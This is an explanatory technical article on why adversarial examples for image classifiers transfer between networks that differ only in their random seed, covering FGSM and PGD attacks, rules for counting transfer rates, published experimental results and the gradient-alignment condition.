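# Why adversarial examples transfer between networks of the same architecture, and whether kernel theory explains it

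## What does it mean for an adversarial example to transfer?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered by a small perturbation chosen so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding such perturbations for every network they studied. The altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. They also found that an image altered to fool one network often fools another that played no part in making it, which researchers call transfer. Transfer matters for security because an attacker who cannot inspect a deployed model can compute the attack on their own model and then try it on the deployed one. It is also important for theory, since it suggests that the errors come from something the networks have in common.

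In the simplest case, two networks have the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers and connections) and the same training data, and differ only in the random choices made during training. One candidate explanation for transfer between them draws on a theory of very wide networks. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) used this theory in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* to compute adversarial examples without access to a trained network's weights. Other explanations attribute transfer to patterns in the training data.

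### Making an adversarial example

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, here an image written as a list of pixel values, and returns a score for each possible label. It predicts the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss $L(f(x), y)$, which is large when a wrong label scores higher than the correct label, $y$. An attacker changes the image rather than the weights, and can use the input gradient, $g = \nabla_x L(f(x), y)$, to do so. For each pixel value, $g$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases.

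An altered image $\tilde{x} = x + \eta$ is an adversarial example for $f$ if $f$ classifies $x$ correctly but $\tilde{x}$ wrongly, and the perturbation $\eta$ is no larger than a limit $\epsilon$, called the budget. The size of $\eta$ depends on the norm used to measure it. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute entry of $\eta$, so a budget of $\epsilon$ lets each pixel value change by at most $\epsilon$. Budgets often appear as fractions such as 8/255 because image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line length of $\eta$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.74. With the same $\ell_2$ budget, an attacker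 could instead change only three values, each across its whole range.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) by treating the loss as linear close to $x$. Under that approximation a perturbation raises the loss by $\eta \cdot g$, the sum of the products $\eta_i g_i$ over all pixel values. Each product is largest when $\eta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and uses the whole budget, which gives

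$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right).$$

The sign function replaces every positive entry of the gradient with +1 and every negative entry with −1. Each pixel changes only slightly, but thousands of these changes all push the loss up, and the predicted rise is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best single step follows the gradient itself, $\eta = \epsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) call this version the fast gradient method in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*.

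Networks are only roughly linear over a distance $\epsilon$, so one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\right)\right).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a pixel value has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ returns it to the edge of the permitted range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked networks for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used a budget of 8 levels, a random starting point inside that budget and seven steps of 2 levels each. Seven such steps could move a pixel value 14 levels, so the projection is needed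 to keep the change within 8.

An attacker computes the perturbation on a source network and then tries it on a target network. An attack that fools the source more often may fool the target less often. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared FGSM with a ten-step version on 1,000 photographs at a budget of 16/255. FGSM fooled the source, a ResNet-50, on 49.2% of the images, and the ten-step attack fooled it on 99.6%. On a VGG-16, a target with a different architecture, FGSM succeeded on 54.6% of the images and the ten-step attack on 36.5%.

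### What a random seed changes

The random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run. These include the starting weights, the order of the training images and usually small changes to each image, such as crops or flips (data augmentation). Some recipes also switch off randomly chosen units at each step (dropout). Two runs with different seeds still share the architecture, the training set and the recipe, which includes the loss, the learning rate and the length of training.

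Changing only the starting weights probably gives networks about as varied as changing all of these random choices, at least when training is long. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), test accuracy across 4,000 runs of 64 passes through the data had a standard deviation of 0.160% when starting weights, data order and augmentation all varied, and 0.158% when only the starting weights did. Spread in accuracy is a coarse measure, though, and could miss differences in the input gradients.

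Fixing the seed doesn't remove all randomness, because graphics processors can return very slightly different results for the same calculation. According to *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), no seed controls this variation; a user can only switch it on or off. The difference in a single operation was 0.003% in one test, but it grows quickly during training. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), the weights of runs on a graphics processor diverged within 100 steps even with every other source of randomness held constant, while runs on an ordinary processor gave identical predictions.

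Transfer between seeds is narrower than what much of the literature on transfer covers, and older studies often mix it with other kinds. Szegedy and colleagues grouped networks that differed in their number of layers, regularization or initial weights under "cross model generalization", and treated networks with separate training data as a further case. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, defined "intra-technique" transfer to cover different starting weights or different datasets. They trained five models of each kind on five disjoint sets of 10,000 handwritten digits, so the transfer rates of at least 49% that they report for neural networks reflect a change of data as well as any change of seed. In their tests on handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues listed attacks computed on an independently initialized and trained copy of the target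 separately from attacks computed on a different architecture.

The cleanest design for this question is in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), where Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the seed. A looser design is to train one network for a few passes over the data, copy it, and continue training the two copies separately. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2025) warns against treating such copies as independent, because the copies share their early training.

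### How researchers count a transfer

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made using the source network that also fool the target network. Published rates depend on several choices that this definition doesn't specify.

An attack may be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where only a label the attacker chose in advance counts. Liu and colleagues measured how often both kinds transfer between architectures, using 100 photographs that all five of their networks classified correctly. When they altered the images to fool a VGG-16, a ResNet-50 misclassified 83% of them. When they altered the images to make the VGG-16 output a chosen label, with distortions of similar size, the ResNet-50 gave that label for 2% of them. Gupta and colleagues used the stricter, targeted criterion for their ten networks.

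The choice of denominator also matters. Suppose someone attacks a source network with 100 images and records what the source and target networks predict before and after the attack. The numbers below are invented.

| Images | Source, clean image | Target, clean image | Source, altered image | Target, altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 24 | right | right | wrong | right |
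| 30 | right | right | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

With the same two networks and the same attack, the success rate can be 46%, 40% or 60%, depending on which images are counted. Wang and colleagues count all altered images, of which the target misclassifies 46 out of 100, or 46%. The target had already misclassified ten of those 46 before the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the target classified correctly beforehand, which gives 36 out of 90, or 40%. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) also requires that the source classified the clean image correctly and that the attack fooled the source, which gives 36 out of 60, or 60%.

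Other conventions fall in between or are ambiguous. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) and *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) both calculate the rate among the examples that fooled the source. The source already misclassified the ten images in the last row, so it is unclear whether they "fool" it. If they do, the rate becomes 46 out of 70, about 66%. The formula of Papernot and colleagues counts every image on which the target's prediction changes, which would include changes from one wrong label to another, but their tables report the share of examples misclassified.

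The strictest rule separates transfer from the accuracy of the two networks and from the strength of the attack on the source. This matters for the FGSM results of Wang and colleagues, where the attack fooled the target, a VGG-16, on more images than it fooled the source, a ResNet-50, so on at least 5.4% of the images the target was wrong although the attack had failed on the source. But under this rule, the conditional rate can look high for a reason unrelated to the direction of the attack. A weak attack fools the source only on the images that are easiest to push across a boundary, and those may be easy for the target as well. The rules nearly agree when the networks are accurate and the attack nearly always fools the source. They differ most for FGSM and for inaccurate networks.

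The target's robustness also affects the count. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) argues that a measure of transfer should show how useful a source is regardless of how robust the target is, and it plots success against distortion size instead of fixing one budget. Two networks that differ only in their random seed should be about equally robust, so the target's robustness is less of a concern here than across architectures, though the choice of budget still matters.

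Each of these rates should be compared with the rate for random noise of the same size. Otherwise, a high rate might only mean that the target is fragile or makes many mistakes anyway. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why noise is normally weak: its expected dot product with any fixed direction is zero, so the effects of changing different pixels mostly cancel. If all 3,072 entries of the input gradient had the same magnitude, an FGSM perturbation would raise the loss about 55 times as much as a typical random-sign perturbation of the same size in both norms.

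Szegedy and colleagues tested their classifiers on noisy images as well as adversarial ones. A heavily regularized linear digit classifier misclassified 21.1% of the images they had altered to fool a small neural network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images, so these errors are not evidence of transfer. In another test, they trained two networks of the same architecture on separate halves of the data. Images altered to fool one network caused 5.9% errors on the other, against 2.4% for Gaussian noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations by a little more than half, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of the enlarged size caused only 2.7%.

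### Why transfer between seeds is a puzzle

Szegedy and colleagues wrote that one would naturally expect the exact perturbation to be "a random artifact of the normal variability" between training runs. Evidence about the networks' weights supports that expectation. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network early in training, changed as little as one weight in the copy, and then trained both on identical data in identical order. The two reliably ended with different weights, with a region of higher loss on the straight line between them. Networks from different seeds start far apart. Tian and colleagues note that the straight line between the final weights of two such networks often stays at low loss if the networks are very small and trained on handwritten digits, but that for larger ones, such as ResNets on CIFAR-10, finding a low-loss path typically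 takes a specialized procedure.

Two networks with different weights can still have the same adversarial examples. For instance, reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes, so its adversarial examples stay the same. But networks trained from different seeds do not compute the same function. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) compared CIFAR-10 networks trained from different starting weights and found that they predict different labels for some images.

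Both networks give the correct label for most ordinary images. This constrains the values of the two functions at those images but seems to constrain their slopes nearby only a little, and FGSM and PGD exploit the slopes. To a first approximation, a perturbation $\eta$ computed on the source raises the target's loss by $\eta \cdot g_{\text{target}}$, where $g_{\text{target}}$ is the target's own input gradient. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, two unrelated gradients would be almost perpendicular, and the attack would raise the target's loss little more than random noise would. Why do two networks that started from different random weights, and ended with different ones, have input gradients that point in similar directions?

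## How often do attacks transfer between networks that differ only in their seed?

About 90% of attacks transfer between ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds when the perturbations can use the full budget of 8/255. Only about 5% transfer when the attack stops as soon as it fools the source network. *TREND* (Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, 2020) measured both rates on the same networks. The earliest experiments on transfer could not measure either rate because they changed the training data or the architecture along with the seed.

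### Early experiments changed more than the seed

Szegedy and colleagues published tables of transfer rates across models and across training sets, but none includes a pair of networks that differ only in seed. The closest is the pair already described, which was trained on separate halves of the data. Images altered to fool one network caused a 5.9% error rate in the other, and the rate in the reverse direction was 8.2%. With enlarged perturbations the two rates were 43% and 27%, so transfer can depend heavily on which of two similar networks is the source. The rates before enlargement were low partly because the attack searched for the smallest perturbation that would fool the source.

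Papernot and colleagues used networks with four convolutional layers followed by two layers of 100 units, and trained each for ten passes over a separate set of 10,000 digits. They attacked with FGSM, using a budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times 8/255. For each source network, they altered 10,000 test images and measured the share that each of the other networks misclassified. The lowest share was the 49% mentioned above.

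The same experiment included logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers, and every transfer rate between those models was above 94%. The training loss of logistic regression has a single minimum, so the starting weights have little influence on where training ends, and any differences between the trained models came mainly from their data. Training on a different set of 10,000 digits therefore need not reduce transfer by much. The lower rates among neural networks could come from their random starting weights or from a greater sensitivity to which digits they were trained on, and this experiment does not separate the two effects.

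Papernot and colleagues also attacked models of different kinds, each trained on all 50,000 digits. The neural network misclassified 38.27% of the examples made on that network itself, but a much smaller share of those made on other kinds of model, such as decision trees and support vector machines, and in one case only 0.82%. These rates are well below the 49% minimum between neural networks, but the two experiments are hard to compare because the FGSM budget here was slightly smaller (0.25), too small to fool the source network most of the time, and the perturbations made on decision trees were much smaller still.

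### Rates between seeds on small photographs

Ravikumar and colleagues trained ResNet18 and two versions of VGG11, an older convolutional design, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. One version of VGG11 used batch normalization, which rescales the outputs of each layer during training, and the other did not. They trained some networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and others with Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight. Every network was trained on the same 45,000 images for 400 passes.

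They used the strictest counting rule described earlier, which counts only images that both networks classified correctly before the attack and on which the attack fooled the source network. Their PGD attack took 40 steps within a budget of 8/255.

They also tried two attacks that look for short perturbations. DeepFool repeatedly estimates the nearest decision boundary and steps toward it until the label changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes the $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation while requiring a wrong label to outscore the right one by a margin $\kappa$. The perturbation stops at the boundary when $\kappa = 0$ but must go well past it when $\kappa = 30$. The table gives the mean transfer rates between networks that differ only in their seed.

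| Data and network | PGD, trained with SGD | PGD, trained with Adam | Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0, SGD | Carlini–Wagner, κ = 30, SGD | DeepFool, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 89.9% | 98.2% | 3.9% | 82.9% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 58.6% | 51.8% | 6.3% | 95.1% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 with batch normalization | 83.0% | 49.1% | 3.4% | 86.8% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 88.5% | 92.9% | 4.5% | 82.8% | 4.3% |
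| CIFAR-100, VGG11 | 66.4% | 57.7% | 6.9% | 65.2% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG11 with batch normalization | 71.5% | 63.5% | 3.7% | 46.9% | 3.8% |

For the SGD-trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, the PGD transfer rate had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so the choice of seeds hardly matters. The architecture matters far more. With the same dataset, attack and kind of training, VGG11s share about 59% of their adversarial examples and ResNet18s about 90%.

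Some of the VGG11 rates can mislead because PGD often failed to fool the source network. For Adam-trained VGG11s on CIFAR-10, PGD fooled the source on an average of 3,288 images, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled it on 8,277. About half of PGD's successes transferred, which gives the 51.8% in the table. Dividing the same number of transfers by 8,277 would give about 20%. PGD probably failed because the input gradient was close to zero at many images, which happens when a network is extremely confident in its label and leaves PGD with no direction to follow. The ResNet18 rates don't have this problem, because PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the source on almost exactly the same number of images.

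The contrast between 90% and 4% for the same ResNet18s comes partly from the length of the perturbations. With $\kappa = 0$, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the source with perturbations of average $\ell_2$ length 0.178. PGD perturbations averaged 1.409, about eight times as long. If the target's boundary is about as close as the source's and the target is nearly linear over these distances, a perturbation fools the target when its component along the target's gradient is longer than 0.178. A PGD perturbation of average length therefore needs a cosine of about 0.13 with the target's gradient, while a Carlini–Wagner perturbation of average length needs a cosine of 1.

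Two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a PGD transfer rate of 90% is strong evidence that the networks' gradients are related. But the rough calculation shows that the gradients don't have to be nearly parallel to produce that rate. An explanation that predicts almost identical gradients for every seed therefore predicts more similarity than the transfer rate requires.

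Perturbations of similar length can transfer at very different rates. On the Adam-trained ResNet18s, the Carlini–Wagner attack with $\kappa = 30$ produced perturbations with an average length of 0.265, and 25.1% of them transferred. DeepFool's perturbations were slightly longer, averaging 0.283, but only 3.7% transferred. Ravikumar and colleagues attribute the difference to confidence. Attacks that stop at the decision boundary produce perturbations that are tailored to the source network and that it misclassifies with low confidence.

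### Perturbing the image and perturbing internal layers

Gupta and colleagues used ten ResNet18s to test whether transfer depends on where in the network the attacker adds the perturbation. All ten networks reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They took 20 images from one class and searched for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that would make a network assign all 20 to one chosen wrong class. They optimized the pattern against one, three, five or seven of the networks at once, then tried it on others and counted a success only when a network predicted the chosen class.

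Patterns added to the raw image succeeded on new networks about as often as on the source networks, or slightly less often. Patterns added to the outputs of an internal layer could fool the source network but mostly failed on the others. Among these internal attacks, patterns for the first of the four layers tested transferred best, but still only occasionally.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the ten networks compute similar functions of the image but represent it differently in their internal layers. A change to the pixels has the same meaning in every network, whereas a change to the fifth layer is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and another network's units may carry the same information in a different order or mixture. The first layer may be a partial exception because the networks' representations have diverged least there. If this is right, two networks can share adversarial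 examples without sharing internal features, and any explanation of transfer has to be about the function from image to label.

The result for raw images is limited evidence about individual input gradients, because a universal pattern has to work on 20 images at once and so favours directions that separate the two classes in general over directions peculiar to one image. Two networks could agree on the general directions but disagree on the image-specific ones. Each image also shifts the success rate by five percentage points, and similar rates on the source and target networks don't prove that the same images succeeded on both.

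The budgets were also large, allowing each value to change by up to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest budget is about 64 levels out of 255, eight times the budget of Ravikumar and colleagues. If the values were first divided by their standard deviation, as is common with CIFAR-10, the smallest budget is about 16 levels, still twice theirs. Budgets this large help explain the success under the strict targeted rule.

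### Rates on ImageNet

ImageNet, with more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, is a harder test. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who knows the target's architecture, training data and strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but not its final weights. The attacker is uncertain about these because the starting weights and the batches of training images are random, and both change with the seed.

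One attack uses several networks saved during a single long training run. In that run, the learning rate repeatedly jumps up and falls again, and the algorithm adds a little noise to the updates. Each step of the attack follows the gradient of a different saved network. The attack's success rate on ImageNet reached 94%.

Attacking several independently trained networks together also works, but it takes more training compute. On ImageNet, Gubri and colleagues needed the equivalent of 4.3 to 4.9 such networks, depending on the attack and the norm, to match the success of their saved networks on a target of the same architecture. Across their datasets and attacks, the saved networks raised transfer rates within the same architecture by 1.6 to 82.0 percentage points over a baseline with the same training compute. For the 82-point gain, the baseline must have succeeded at most 18% of the time,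 so transfer rates within one architecture can be far below the 90% that Ravikumar and colleagues found for ResNet18.

Part of the gain may come from having fewer vanishing gradients. Gubri and colleagues observed that gradients vanish more often on ordinary networks than on their saved ones, and an attack cannot transfer if it has no gradient to follow. But the benefit of independent networks also suggests that each network's gradient has errors of its own, since averaging identical gradients would achieve nothing. Suppose that the input gradients of any two networks have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.3. The average of five such gradients has a cosine of about 0.45 with the gradient of a sixth network, because the seed-specific parts partly cancel while the shared part remains.

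*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found the same pattern in a deployed classifier. Attacks computed on one copy retrained from a different seed still worked, though less well than direct attacks, and using more copies let the attacker make smaller perturbations. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, saw no clear benefit from attacking more networks at once. Their perturbations already worked nearly as well on new networks as on the networks they were computed on, which left little room for improvement.

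### Recent comparisons and what they count as the same architecture

Several recent studies compare transfer between networks that share an architecture with transfer between networks that don't, but most include no pairs that differ only in their seed. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* reports the largest controlled comparison, which covers 60 networks that distinguish real from manipulated faces. There is one network for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data, so any two with the same architecture differ in their pretraining, their data or both.

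That study limited perturbations to 8/255 and counted an attack as successful if the target detector classified a manipulated image as real. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, mean success between detectors with the same architecture was 21% to 32%, depending on the architecture. Most averages for pairs with different architectures were 15% or lower. Among pairs matched for pretraining and data, sharing an architecture raised success by 22.3 percentage points under AutoAttack and by 13.5 points under a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack designed to survive small rotations, shifts and noise.

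Pretraining complicates these figures because detectors pretrained in the same way probably began their final training from the same stored weights, at least when they also shared an architecture. They therefore resemble copies of one network more than runs from separate seeds. Shared pretraining added 9.4 points under AutoAttack and 21.3 points under the other attack. The study ran each combination only once, which it lists as a limitation because it could not measure the variation between seeds.

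Other studies use "same architecture" more loosely or leave such pairs out:

- Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, compare families of networks. A pair within a family consists of a small version and a larger one, for example DenseNet121 and a bigger DenseNet.
- Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, include groups of networks with a common architecture, but each network normally has its own portion of the data and its own learning rate and other settings.
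- Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compare different architectures from a public library of image classifiers.
- Wang and colleagues list a ResNet-50 among their targets, but it is the source network itself, and all the other targets have different architectures or added defences.

Only the rates in the table of seed-only results share a counting rule and a known difference between source and target. They are most directly comparable within a column, where the attack is also the same. Papernot and colleagues report 49%, but their source and target were also trained on different data, and their attack had a much larger budget. Gupta and colleagues count a transfer only when the target predicts the wrong label the attacker chose. The deepfake study uses a task with two labels and counts attacks whether or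 not they fooled the source. Gubri and colleagues report 94%, but they used many saved networks together as one source.

### What raises or lowers the rate

Attacks usually transfer more often when the perturbation budget is larger. Ravikumar and colleagues fitted a curve to the transfer rate at different attack strengths and found that it rose throughout. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) also reports that the rate increased with the budget, in a test of two Inception v3 networks trained on ImageNet from different initial weights. But Gupta and colleagues found that larger budgets made their perturbations more successful on the source network and no better at transferring. Their budgets began at a level where other attacks may already have reached most of their effect, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

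The effect of taking more steps is harder to establish for networks that differ only in their seed. The ten-step attack of Wang and colleagues fooled a VGG-16 less often than FGSM did, but the source was a ResNet-50, and the lower rate may be due to details of that architecture. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next, raised the ten-step rate from 36.5% to 57.9%, slightly above FGSM. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* found more generally that the kinds of adversarial example that are harder to train against are less likely to transfer. But Ravikumar and colleagues measured transfer rates of around 90% or more between ResNet18s using 40 steps of PGD. Taking many steps evidently does not prevent transfer between seeds, though a fair test would vary the number of steps on a fixed set of pairs that differ only in seed.

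The choice of optimizer can affect transfer even when both networks use the same one. Changing both networks from SGD to Adam raised the PGD transfer rate between ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 from 89.9% to 98.2%, but lowered it from 83.0% to 49.1% between VGG11s with batch normalization. Ravikumar and colleagues also found that examples transferred to SGD-trained ResNet18s more often from Adam-trained sources (95.3%) than from SGD-trained ones. Some networks seem to be better sources than others, regardless of how closely their training matches the target's.

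None of these experiments isolates the effect of training augmentation, the random crops and flips that most recipes apply to the images. In the deepfake study, the attacker averages over rotated and shifted copies of the altered image, but the detectors' training stays the same. This attack's mean success rate across all pairs of detectors was 12.3 points higher than AutoAttack's. It also required a margin of confidence, so the transformations may not account for the whole difference.

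Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made during training, affects both the source and the target of an attack. Awad and colleagues altered 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255 and measured how accurately the targets classified them. Adversarially trained targets classified 48.1% of the images correctly when the source had ordinary training, but only 13.2% when the source was adversarially trained. For ordinary targets, the figures were 32.9% and 26.6%. The two kinds of target cannot be compared directly, because these figures include mistakes that the targets would have made on unaltered images. But each comparison between sources uses the same targets, and attacks from adversarially trained sources transferred better to both kinds.

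Those pairs also differ in architecture or size. Mądry and colleagues found a compatible result in networks that had the same basic architecture but started from different random weights, although their layer widths sometimes varied too. Training the target network on PGD examples made it more accurate on attacks from every kind of source network except those also trained on PGD examples. Adversarial training appears to remove many of the directions that ordinary networks share but leave others that adversarially trained networks share.

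Mądry and colleagues also compared narrower and wider networks, and found that attacks between two wide, PGD-trained networks succeeded less often than attacks between two narrower ones with the same training. One might expect the opposite from a theory in which wider networks have more similar gradients. The result is weak evidence against such a theory, though, because the wider networks may have learned to resist perturbations better, and attacks succeed less often against a more robust target even if the two networks' gradients point in exactly the same direction.

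## What must two networks share for an attack on one to fool the other?

An attack on one network fools another when both are sensitive to some of the same changes in the image. The gradient cosine, the cosine of the angle between the two networks' input gradients at the same image, measures how much of this sensitivity they share. If networks were linear, a small cosine would often be enough for transfer. Real networks are nonlinear, so an attack that takes many steps can transfer even when the cosine at the original image is close to zero.

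### The first-order condition

A network's margin at an image $x$ is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The network misclassifies the image when the margin is negative. Let $m_t(x)$ be the target's margin, and let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the source's and the target's margins at $x$. An $\ell_2$ attack of size $\epsilon$ moves the image against the source's gradient, $\eta = -\epsilon\, g_s / \lVert g_s \rVert$. If the target is nearly linear over that distance, its margin becomes

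$$m_t(x + \eta) \approx m_t(x) - \epsilon \,\lVert g_t \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\cos\theta$ is the gradient cosine. The attack therefore transfers when

$$\cos\theta > \frac{m_t(x)}{\epsilon \,\lVert g_t \rVert}.$$

Suppose the target's margin is 1, its gradient has length 4 and the budget is 1. A direct attack on the target would lower the margin by 4. The attack from the source lowers it by 4 times the cosine of the angle between the two networks' gradients, so it succeeds if the cosine exceeds 0.25, which it does even when the gradients are 75 degrees apart. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.018 with the target's gradient, so it lowers the margin by only about 0.07.

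The required cosine rises as the budget shrinks. In the same example, a budget of 0.25 requires a cosine of 1 because a direct attack only just reaches the boundary, as with the Carlini–Wagner attack at $\kappa = 0$.

Attacks usually follow the gradient of the loss rather than the margin. With two labels, these gradients lie along the same line. With more labels, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss combines the gradients of the margins against all the wrong labels, weighting each by the probability the network gives that label. Two networks that disagree about the most likely wrong label can therefore have loss gradients with a low cosine similarity, even if their margins against each label have similar gradients.

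Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attack uses only the signs of the source's gradient. It lowers the target's margin by $\epsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i})\, g_{t,i}$, whereas a direct attack lowers it by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_{t,i}|$. The ratio of these sums replaces the cosine. It depends on how often the signs agree, with each pixel weighted by the size of the target's gradient there. For the transferred attack to have a quarter of the direct attack's effect, the signs must agree on pixels that carry 62.5% of that weight. If the entries of the two gradients behave like correlated normal variables with mean zero, the ratio roughly equals the cosine, so the cosine is still a reasonable guide.

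### Three factors that affect transfer

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived the corresponding result for the loss. To first order, an $\ell_2$ attack from the source raises the target's loss by the gradient cosine times the increase a direct attack would achieve. They call this factor gradient alignment.

The size of the target's gradient also matters, because it determines how much damage a perfectly aligned attack could do. It does not depend on the choice of source network.

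Their remaining factor is the variability of the source's loss surface, which they define as the variance of its loss at a given image when the source is retrained on different samples of data. This factor does not appear in the first-order formula, but it matters because an attack on an irregular surface can end at a peak that exists only in that one network. For networks that share their training data, the relevant quantity would be the variance across random seeds.

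Demontis and colleagues tested these factors on images of the digits 8 and 9, using support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests. They trained the sources and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images. For each kind of model, the strongly regularized version had smaller input gradients, resisted direct attacks better and made a better source than the weakly regularized version. Pairs with better-aligned gradients also had more similar perturbations, and attacks between them came closer to matching the success of direct attacks. The main findings also held for Android malware detectors, where the attacker could only add up to 30 features to each program.

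Most of those pairs combined different kinds of model, so their alignment probably varied far more than it does between networks that differ only in their random seed. The tests show that alignment can be used to tell good sources from bad ones when it varies widely, but they are weaker evidence about the small differences within one architecture.

### Changing the cosine on purpose

A more direct test is to train networks to have a particular gradient cosine and then measure transfer. Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) got this idea from a correlation they report in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*. To remove adversarial noise, they inserted autoencoders (networks that reconstruct their input) at up to three points in LeNet, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. They computed attacks on the version with all three autoencoders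 and tried them on six versions with one or two. For each of three attacks, the correlation between gradient cosine and transfer rate was at least 0.99.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the six versions form two clusters. The three that had an autoencoder at the input, like the source, had cosines with the source of 0.65 to 0.77, while the three without one had cosines of 0.19 to 0.25. Two well-separated clusters can produce a correlation near 1 whatever the relationship is at the cosines in between.

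Adam and colleagues next trained eight pairs of LeNets to have parallel gradients and eight pairs to have perpendicular ones. They counted only transfers that would escape a detector that flags disagreement between the two networks. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs.

Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, extended the experiment to pairs with opposite gradients and to pairs where the cosine between the gradients was not constrained. The two networks in a pair had the same architecture and training data but different starting weights, and a penalty kept their gradients similar in length. An adversarial example made on one network counted as transferring if the other classified the original image correctly but misclassified the altered one. The table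 gives the transfer rate in each direction, averaged over 20 pairs. The cosines come from five pairs per row.

| Training goal for the gradients | Mean cosine | Iterative sign attack | High-confidence Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 27%, 31% | 4%, 5% |
| Parallel | not reported | 72%, 74% | 70%, 69% |
| Perpendicular | 0.00 | 12%, 13% | 2%, 2% |
| Opposite | −0.91 | 44%, 49% | 46%, 49% |

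The first three rows fit the first-order condition. Making the gradients perpendicular roughly halved the transfer rate, and making them parallel more than doubled it. The first row also gives a rare measurement of the cosine between the gradients of ordinary networks with different starting weights. That cosine is 0.21, well above the chance level of about 0.04 for 784-pixel digit images but far below the value of 1 that kernel theory predicts for very wide networks once their starting functions are removed.

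The last row contradicts the first-order condition. If the gradients point in opposite directions, an attack on the source should make the target more confident in the correct label, yet almost half of the attacks transferred. Adam and colleagues suggest that training did not make the gradients perfectly opposite, or that the attack overshot a peak in the target's confidence and reached a point where confidence was lower. The first effect seems too small, since the target's confidence should still clearly rise at a cosine of −0.91. Overshooting is more plausible because the iterative attack had a budget of 1.0, which is enough to turn black into white on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

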